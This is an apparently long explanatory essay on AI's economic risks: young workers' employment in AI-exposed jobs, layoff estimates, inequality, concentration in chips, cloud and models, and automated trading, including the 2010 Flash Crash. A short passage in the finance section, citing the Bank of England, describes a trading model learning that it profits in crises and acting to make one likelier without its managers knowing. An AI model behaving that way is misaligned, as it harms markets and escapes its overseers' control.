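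Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them.

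A gap of 19% doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19% of these jobs. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, there is one fewer programmer and one more nurse, so the gap widens even though nobody is out of work. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of displacement across the whole economy.

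They also don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. A causal link is supported by the finding that employment fell where people used AI to automate tasks but held steady or grew where they used it to complement their own work. Higher interest rates or remote working would not obviously produce that pattern, and the gap persists when technology firms are excluded. The case is weakened because employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and because accounting for education shrinks the gap. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also acknowledge that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method used.

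Other studies of young people have conflicting results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that employment among new graduates with the most exposed degrees was initially down by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. They compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no increase in 2026.

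Both results could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop has lost earnings without becoming unemployed, and a bad year for the most exposed subjects may hardly change the average for all graduates. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland did find that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing jobs faster, which fits the fall in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed.

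Across the economy as a whole, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection in October between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, as EconoTimes reported in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly changed with the arrival of AI either. Hampole and Papanikolaou offer a reason why displacement might not show up in such totals. They found that AI strongly substituted for people in individual tasks but had modest effects on overall employment, because firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more people for other work.

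### Why do the counts of lost jobs differ so much?

Exposure, announced layoffs and net job loss are three different quantities, though public debate often treats them as estimates of the same thing. Exposure measures what AI could affect, and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that researchers are careful not to equate it with job loss. A highly exposed job can be safe or even become more valuable. Hampole and Papanikolaou found that it matters how exposure is spread across a worker's tasks. If AI takes over two of ten tasks, the worker can put more effort into the other eight, but there is less room to shift effort if AI does a fifth of every task.

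Attributed layoffs are job cuts that a company announces and blames on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count misses jobs that firms leave unfilled, which is how most of the adjustment seems to be happening. It can also include cuts made for other reasons, since investors take AI as a better explanation than falling sales. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, although AI had not become less capable in between. Some companies may also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work of the people they lay off.

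Net job loss is the difference between actual employment and what it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the second number, so every estimate depends on a model. Goldman Sachs estimated the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. At that pace, US unemployment would take nearly eighty years to rise from 4% to 10%, its peak after the financial crisis, even if none of the displaced workers found other work.

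Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres had grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from this number would not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the layoffs are announced cuts at particular firms, while the construction figure is a comparison with a trend. The two figures also cover different people, and the construction jobs end when the building is finished.

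The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for September. The rate fell to 4.0% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The low rate rules out mass unemployment so far, but it doesn't show that the labour market is healthy.

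### Could existing methods automate most office work?

Firms may have barely started to use existing AI. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025 that current methods could automate most white-collar work even if algorithmic progress stalled, provided that companies collected enough of the right data on each job. A company could record how its claims handlers deal with thousands of cases, have experts mark the outcomes, and train a model on the recordings with reinforcement learning. It could then repeat the process for other office work, such as payroll and procurement. This would be laborious, but total spending on office wages is so large that it might still be profitable.

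This is the strongest argument for Dafoe's first channel because it doesn't depend on new ideas. It does depend on more training, so the resulting AI would be more capable than today's. It also has no bearing on whether the AI of 2017 could have done the same, since Douglas and Bricken had in mind the methods behind large language models.

Whether automating a task is profitable depends on how many people do it. Suppose that gathering the data and training a model for one task costs $50 million (an invented figure). If half a million clerks, who cost $60,000 a year each, spend a tenth of their time on the task, employers spend $3 billion a year on it and the model pays for itself within a week or so. If only 200 specialists do it, at the same salary and for the same share of their time, employers spend $1.2 million a year and the model takes more than forty years to pay for itself. Employers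 would therefore automate common tasks first, and many rare ones might never be worth automating. A general-purpose model that can learn a task from a handful of examples would make more of the rare tasks worth automating.

Much of what people know about their jobs is also hard to record. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, gained through practice and watching others. Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew in those that rely on tacit knowledge. More data, such as recordings of every meeting and phone call at a firm, might codify some tacit knowledge. But many decisions at work have no clear right answer for an expert to identify, or have one that becomes known only years later.

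Jason Furman chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff. He estimated that about ten people with AI could now do much of its analytical work, EconoTimes reported, but he thought meetings, testimony and persuasion were harder to automate. A cut of that size across all offices would be an economic upheaval. Yet Casey Mulligan, another former economist at the council, said AI tools he had built in two federal offices helped raise demand for economists. That can happen if people ask for more analysis once it becomes cheaper.

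Firms are also slow to adopt AI they could already use. According to Goldman's analysis of a Census Bureau survey, 25.0% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, including those where it did very little, and another 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Usage was above 60% in computing and publishing, but growth had slowed among the smallest businesses. Actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

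Slow adoption is a weaker reply to Dafoe than it seems, because he assumed that AI stops improving while firms keep installing it. A delay would change when jobs are lost, but not how many. Timing still matters a lot for workers. If a firm needs a third fewer clerks over thirty years, it can cut those jobs by not replacing clerks who retire. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Berger (2026) expects individual roles to change, sometimes quickly and often unpleasantly, but with the changes spread over years and probably decades. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause unemployment as high as in 2009 to 2013 for longer than it lasted then.

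### Inequality without unemployment

Inequality can grow a great deal even if everyone keeps a job. In the invented example above, when AI does a tenth of labour's tasks at a twentieth of the cost, total wages rise by about 7%, while the machine owners' income rises by more than a third. Labour's share of income, the part of a country's income that workers receive as pay and benefits, falls from 60% to 54%.

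How much this matters depends on who owns the capital. If every household held an equal portion of the country's shares, a fall in labour's share would move money from people's wages to their own dividends. In the United States the richest tenth of households own more than four-fifths of the shares that households hold, so most of the gain would go to people who are already rich. (It would be more concentrated still if only a few AI companies made the profits.)

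Machines much simpler than today's AI have already widened the pay gap between workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) that 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades came about because pay fell, relative to other workers, for those who did routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. This supports Dafoe better than any of the employment figures do, because pay became much more unequal without mass unemployment as society applied ordinary technology more widely.

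The evidence on AI itself is thinner. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured their exposure to AI from records of what people asked Claude to do. It found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The loss was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no significant loss. The losses totaled about $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

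These results are hard to reconcile with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that firms had adjusted employment and left base pay largely unchanged. The studies used different data and measures of exposure, and bonuses or a change in who holds the jobs might explain part of the difference. A 24.3% loss within about two years would also be extraordinary, so it needs to be confirmed with other data.

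A falling labour share would not by itself prove that AI was responsible. In the United States it fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, before large language models were in use. Economists have blamed automation, trade with China, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms, and they still disagree about how much each contributed.

### When would job loss become systemic?

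Losing a job does lasting damage to the worker. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman's economists found that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a new job, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest. Job loss becomes systemic when it damages the institutions that normally help people through it, or when each loss causes others. Without either effect, even a million job losses spread over many years would be separate harms.

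Job losses can lead to more job losses, because people without wages buy less and the firms they used to buy from need fewer staff. Suppose that every hundred lost jobs lead to the loss of another thirty, those thirty lead to the loss of nine more, and so on. The total would settle at about 143. If every hundred led to the loss of another ninety, the total would reach a thousand. Unemployment benefits and lower interest rates keep these further losses small in an ordinary recession.

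Government benefits depend on tax revenue, much of which comes from work. In the US, payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue, and wages make up most of the income on which people pay income tax. If income moved from wages to profits, a government that taxed profits less than wages would collect less just as more people needed help. The danger is partly political, because the government could respond by taxing capital more, and whether it did might depend on how much leverage workers still had.

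Berger raises a good objection to the bleakest scenario, in which AI causes both very rapid growth and mass unemployment. Somebody has to buy all the extra output. If workers can't afford it, then the owners of capital, governments or foreigners must buy it, and forecasts of this kind rarely explain what these buyers would spend the money on. They could spend it on more AI. Goldman estimates that worldwide investment related to AI exceeds $1 trillion in 2026, and Lichtenberg argues that construction and equipment have so far had a larger measurable effect on hiring than the replacement of office workers. This investment can support demand for a while, but it leaves the economy vulnerable if companies stop building.

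The speed of job loss may matter more than the total. If the United States lost ten million jobs to AI over thirty years, that would be about 28,000 a month, which ordinary hiring could absorb. Over two years, it would be more than 400,000 a month, compared with an average loss of roughly 350,000 between early 2008 and early 2010.

AI that has stopped improving seems unlikely to cause such a burst on its own, since firms would adopt it at different times. But a recession, when firms are cutting staff anyway, could lead many of them to replace workers with AI at the same time, even if they had tested it for years without dismissing anyone. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the decline in routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s happened during or close to recessions, and that these jobs did not come back in the recovery.

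## Does AI push markets towards a few dominant firms and rival national champions?

When AI takes over paid work, people may regain as customers some of what they lose as employees, if firms have to compete on price. In Dafoe's second channel, firms may avoid this competition because their running costs are low and their customers' data improve the service, which attracts more customers. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he named Google, Facebook and Amazon as companies that are very hard to compete with in their core business.

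If AI services in general work like this, a few firms in a few countries will collect most of the gains. Other governments would then have less reason to believe that free trade makes every country richer, and more reason to build up their own national champions. Dafoe thought China had already built up its own by keeping American internet companies out.

### High fixed costs

The argument relies on increasing returns, meaning that a firm's product gets cheaper or better as the firm grows. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the cost side of this for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. Developers pay most of the cost before they have any customers. The compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, while OpenAI charged about a dollar for 100,000 tokens (roughly, syllables) of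 text from GPT-4o, probably close to the cost of producing them.

Fixed costs limit how many firms can survive. Suppose that customers' payments leave the whole industry $60 billion a year after running costs, and that each serious competitor must spend $10 billion a year on training. The market has room for six firms. If training costs triple while the industry's margin doubles, it has room for four. (The figures are invented, but spending on compute for leading models did roughly triple each year for over a decade.)

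Korinek and Vipra add a second pressure. A laboratory with the best model can use it to build the next one faster and pull further ahead. Both pressures depend on AI getting better. If it stopped improving, firms would no longer have to pay for a new model every year, and followers would be trying to match a model that no longer changed. Dafoe's thought experiment therefore removes some of the strongest reasons to expect a monopoly, and the case for one rests more on the data loop.

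### When does data lock in a leader?

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms that compete for the same customers year after year. Each firm's product has a basic value plus an extra value that grows with the data the firm has collected. Suppose both firms learn equally well from data and the leader has already learned all it can. The newcomer then wins only if its basic product is better by at least

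Δ = (1 − δ)(g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …)

where g₀, g₁ and so on are the value per customer that the newcomer still lacks after zero, one or more years of serving the market, and δ is how much next year's money counts compared with this year's.

In an invented example, the leader's data makes the service worth $100 a year more to each customer, the newcomer's basic product is worth $20 more than the leader's, and δ is 0.9. The table shows how much better or worse the newcomer's whole product would be than the leader's if the newcomer took over the market. In one column, each year of data adds $10 until the total reaches $100. In the other, the first year adds $80, the second adds $20, and further data adds nothing.

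| Year | Data keep adding value | Data soon stop adding value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$80 | −$80 |
| 2 | −$70 | $0 |
| 3 | −$60 | +$20 |
| 6 | −$30 | +$20 |
| 11 and later | +$20 | +$20 |
| Lead needed in the basic product (Δ) | $41 | $12 |

When data keep adding value, the newcomer needs a lead of $41 in its basic product and has only $20, so the leader keeps the market. When returns to data diminish quickly, $20 is more than enough. The newcomer must charge at least $80 less than the leader in the first year, but it can earn that back later. Even when data keep adding value, a newcomer would win without any lead in the basic product if its algorithm gained $18 of value from each of the ten years of data, compared with $10 for the leader's.

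The model assumes that somebody will always finance newcomers' early losses, which favours them. In its basic version, the firm that creates more total value always wins, which complicates the case against dominant firms. But customers gain nothing from what the winner learns afterwards, since it can raise its price to match.

The shape of this curve varies widely between products. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, use the smart thermostat as an example of a product that soon stops benefiting from more data, because it learns a household's habits quickly. Google's Nest now has plenty of competitors. Self-driving cars are close to the opposite, because much of their value comes from handling rare events such as dust storms, and collecting data on these takes an enormous number of miles. A thermostat also learns mainly about its own owner. This discourages the owner from switching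 to a new brand, which would have to start learning again, but it doesn't help the maker win new customers. Firms are hardest to dislodge when they learn both about each user and from all users together.

Search engines fit Dafoe's argument best, and already did with the technology of 2017. In the US government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined and used them to improve its results. But Google also paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers, which suggests that data alone did not secure its position.

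The loop is weaker for language models. Korinek and Vipra point out that someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join, and that user data had not been the main source of better models. User data may be becoming more important, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could pull ahead by training them directly on feedback from live users. But a stronger loop does not always increase concentration. Konishi (2026), in *Data Economy and Market Concentration in a Model of Firm Dynamics*, found that better data technology first raised the largest firms' share of sales and then lowered it, though this result comes from a calibrated model rather than data on actual AI markets.

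### Which parts of the industry are concentrated?

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared concentration across the layers of the AI industry using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

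| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | Three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7 |
| Use of leading models | Largest firm, 19% | 1,150 | 9 |

Public debate about AI monopolies is mostly about the last row, which is the least concentrated. Further up the supply chain, one firm sells about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, and factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips. ASML and TSMC are hard to replace because their factories and know-how took decades and vast sums to build. Increasing returns are strong at these stages, but they come from fixed costs and experience and owe almost nothing to user data.

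The model figure probably makes the market look more open than it is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models, so its customers are unusually willing to switch. Among consumers, ChatGPT had a long head start, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But a large rival was still able to attract many users. Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app that same month, though monthly counts include people who don't use an app every week. In narrower applications, such as transcribing meetings, Hagiu and Wright found that many firms had been able to enter because of public datasets and better algorithms.

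Frontier models are much more concentrated by country than by firm. In Akimitsu's data, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American organisations released 68, which together make up nine-tenths of the total. Dafoe's prediction about a few countries has held up better than his prediction about a few companies.

The leading cloud computing companies are growing fast, but they aren't increasing their combined share of the market. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that customers spent $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% and Microsoft's from 20% to 19%, while Google's rose from 13% to 16%. The sum of the squares of these three shares, which is higher when a market is more concentrated, fell from 1,410 to 1,293. Anthropic and SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI,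 entered the top ten for the first time.

Staying in this market takes a great deal of money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made about $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Such commitments can entrench firms by reserving chips and electricity that a newcomer would need, but they can also ruin those firms if demand falls short. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, which compiled the cloud figures, told Haranas that many of the new cloud companies will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

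### How quickly do rivals catch up?

The best evidence against a lasting monopoly in AI models is that anyone can soon download a model nearly as good as the leading one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so other people can run a copy on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly sold closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

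Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The true gap may be longer, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

Some of the catching up may also come from copying. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, describes American accusations that Chinese developers train their models on the output of closed ones, a technique called distillation. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, credits its own designs for its models' progress. 佘 sees K3.1 Pro as supporting Moonshot's account, because the model appeared after Anthropic tightened its defences against copying. The timing is suggestive, but Moonshot could have collected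 output from Anthropic's models before then.

The closed laboratories also keep overtaking one another. OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models in September 2026, and by October Google, which many had dismissed, was competitive again. Two years earlier, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all other models only a year before that.

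This competition has held prices down. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of GPT-4 output by 92% in under 18 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million tokens of output, half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That is also what GPT-4o cost in September 2024. So a token from a strong model has not become cheaper in two years, but it now comes from a far better model. (The bill for a task can still rise, because newer models often write much more before they answer.)

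The three-month gap matters for Dafoe's thought experiment because it exists only while the leaders keep improving their models. If AI stopped improving, open-weight developers would probably match the best closed models within a year, even on the longer estimates, and models would become a commodity. Firms would then have to profit from chips, data centres, or customers' habits and private data. Open weights do little to weaken the advantage of owning chips and data centres, since anyone who downloads a large model still needs expensive hardware to run it.

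### Are governments building national champions?

Governments have done much of what Dafoe predicted. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. It required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, but suspended the ban in November 2025. According to Korinek and Vipra, the United States set aside more than $50 billion to support its semiconductor industry, the European Union €43 billion, and China $47.5 billion through its latest state fund. In August 2025, the US government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

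The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres in February 2025, partly to make Europe less dependent on American technology. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) describes other, less obvious forms of protection, such as requiring local content in the AI supply chain and excluding foreign firms from subsidised computing. Aaronson notes that these policies can discriminate against foreigners even when governments don't intend it.

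It is less clear that these governments acted for the reason Dafoe gave. A government that mainly wanted its champion to profit from increasing returns would help it sell everywhere, because each foreign customer makes it stronger. American export controls instead reduced sales in China for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Fear of a military rival explains the controls much better, and it fits the account in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024), in which states race to secure AI as a national asset before their rivals do. Commercial motives still matter, though. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the proceeds, a deal that is hard to justify on security grounds alone.

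Dafoe's example is also doubtful. China blocked Facebook in 2009, and Google closed its mainland search engine in 2010 after a dispute over censorship. Political control explains both better than any theory about AI markets, even if Chinese companies later benefited.

Governments seem to choose whom to target mostly because of security rivalry. The targeting works because increasing returns have left few suppliers. If a dozen firms made the machines that print advanced chips, China could have bought them elsewhere. The wider retreat from free trade has other causes, since the American tariffs of 2025 also covered goods such as steel, cars and furniture.

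### When is concentration more than expensive?

High prices alone don't make a monopoly a systemic risk. If a dominant chatbot company overcharged 100 million subscribers by $10 a month, it would cost them $12 billion a year, but a competitor or a regulator could end the overcharging.

The risk is systemic when many others depend on one supplier and can't go without it long enough to replace it. Price is a poor guide to this risk. Akimitsu points out that when the price of an input rises, the product's cost rises only in proportion to the input's share of it. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold price rise would add less than 1%. But a manufacturer with no gallium could not make the chip at all.

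The speed of the harm also varies by layer, and not in the order the index suggests. A blockade of Taiwan would stop most production of advanced chips, and replacing the factories would take years. The chips already in data centres would keep working in the meantime, so the AI in use would shrink slowly. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes, or fail by accident. In October 2025 a fault at one cluster of Amazon data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging services around the world for much of a day. Cloud computing scores far lower on the index than chip packaging, but hospitals and payment systems that rely on one provider can't wait for a competitor to build them a data centre. (Several providers may also run the same model, and then they share its errors.)

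Dependence can weaken governments as well. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that market power gives a firm the money and the motive to gain political power, which it can then use to protect its market. Korinek and Vipra fear that concentration in AI could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power, though mainly if AI becomes able to do nearly all cognitive work. A milder version is possible with today's systems. If a government runs its tax office, its hospitals and its army's logistics on one company's cloud, it will hesitate to fine that company heavily or break it up. If the company is foreign, another government may be able to order it to stop the service.

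## Can many automated traders and pricing systems destabilise markets together?

A market with hundreds of competing firms can still fail if their automated systems react badly to one another. Finance is not among Dafoe's four channels, but it is the clearest test of what simple systems can do at scale. Trading firms have run huge numbers of these systems for decades, and the systems act within thousandths of a second. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a failure almost second by second.

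### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their joint findings on 30 September, in the second document of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

Investors were already worried about Greek government debt, and many had withdrawn their offers to buy. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used an algorithm that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume,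 regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they rarely hold much for long. They soon started selling what they had bought.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's algorithm starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-Mini falls by about 3%. |
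| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini falls by another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange halts E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover. |
| 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling. |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

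The algorithm's designers had used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. That stopped working once computers were passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale. The volume in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t − 1)

where B is all the trading that has nothing to do with the algorithm. If k is 5, volume settles at 1.8 times B, and if k is 10, at ten times B. Above about 11 it never settles, and the algorithm sells more every minute until something interrupts it.

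The five-second halt on 6 May interrupted the fall in price. Sellers could not push the price lower during those seconds, and buyers had time to return. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and it sold the other 40,000 or so under the same rule in the next six minutes. There were enough buyers by then that the price rose during these sales, and the rule did no visible damage.

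CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running. But volume is a poor guide here for the same reason as before. A more useful measure is trading by investors who meant to keep their new positions. FOW reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 these investors sold a net 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was smaller than the algorithm's sales.

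The algorithm was probably not the only cause. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, used software that day to place large sell orders he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists dispute how much he contributed.

The trouble spread to individual shares because many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved strangely. Each pause was prudent on its own, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some orders were then filled at placeholder prices that dealers had never expected anyone to accept, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

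This supports Dafoe's general claim well, since the programs were primitive even in 2010 and most of them did what their owners had intended. It supports the word "extreme" much less, because no bank failed and most investors who did nothing for half an hour lost little.

### How could newer AI make a crash worse?

Better AI might have prevented the Flash Crash, because a program that could detect a collapsing price would probably have stopped selling. The danger with newer systems is that many of them will detect the same signal and sell at the same time.

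Suppose that 100 funds each buy or sell $10 million of shares. If they decide independently, most of the purchases and sales cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about $100 million. If they all follow one model, the imbalance is $1 billion. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two funds' decisions raises the typical imbalance from $100 million to about $330 million, so funds don't need identical models to destabilise a market.

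In August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models lost heavily within days, although the wider market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one fund had probably sold in a hurry, which pushed down the prices of shares the others also held.

Borrowing makes such losses spread. A fund with $100 million of its own money and $900 million of loans owns $1 billion of assets. If prices fall by 5%, the fund loses $50 million, half of its own money. To return to holding $10 of assets for every $1 of its own, it must sell $450 million of assets. Those sales push prices down further, and other funds may then have to sell as well.

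Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, examined how AI might worsen such weaknesses. They wrote it for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system. They regard algorithmic monoculture as an old problem, since risk managers already learn the same theory from the same textbooks, but one that AI may make worse. They worry more about dependence on a few suppliers, and most about the difficulty of monitoring complex systems.

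A supplier's failure could do damage even without panic selling. In one scenario from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), an outage of a widely used model leaves many firms unable to make urgent payments. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a legal version, in which a court decision over copyright or private data makes a supplier's model unusable, even for a bank that keeps spare servers in case of an outage.

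Bank runs could also become faster. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, using little more than phones and group chats. If depositors let AI agents move their savings, the agents could do it overnight in response to the same rumour. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* argues that financial stress can now unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. It also argues that AI could stabilise the system, depending partly on the objectives people give it. An agent told to protect one customer's money has good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank would survive if everyone waited.

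Firms may also not understand their own trading strategies. The Bank of England describes how a trading model could learn that it earns more in a crisis and act to make one more likely, without its managers intending this or knowing about it. Cecchetti and colleagues compare the problem of hidden risks to the case of the insurer AIG in 2008. Its trading partners could not see most of its exposures and hurried to end their contracts when it got into difficulty.

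### What have the authorities actually observed?

These are all scenarios. Cecchetti and colleagues judged that flash crashes have had limited effects so far, because prices soon recovered and few institutions suffered. They also found that EU banks had only partly adopted AI, but warned that their most detailed figures, from spring 2023, were out of date.

In a 2024 British survey reported by the Bank of England, firms said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Trading firms and hedge funds were experimenting with neural networks, mostly within fixed rules and with human supervision. No technique consistently beat the others. A strategy that could trade autonomously would need far more good data than many markets produce.

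The Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked again a year later and found little evidence that firms used advanced AI in core trading, lending or insurance decisions (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). One main reason was that firms thought such systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. The committee expected the risk to financial stability to rise, perhaps quickly, as the technology improved and firms became more willing to use it. If AI stopped improving, as in Dafoe's thought experiment, this incentive to adopt it would be weaker.

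Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a similar account in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in a news report carried by Euronext, found that 52% of finance firms already used AI agents. The speech and the survey are compatible, because a bank counts as a user even if its agent only summarises documents.

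The absence of evidence is only partly reassuring, because authorities are still working out how to monitor these risks. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named dependence on suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks and poorly governed models as vulnerabilities. Its October report the next year examined how regulators could monitor AI adoption and proposed indicators for tracking these vulnerabilities (Financial Stability Board, 2025).

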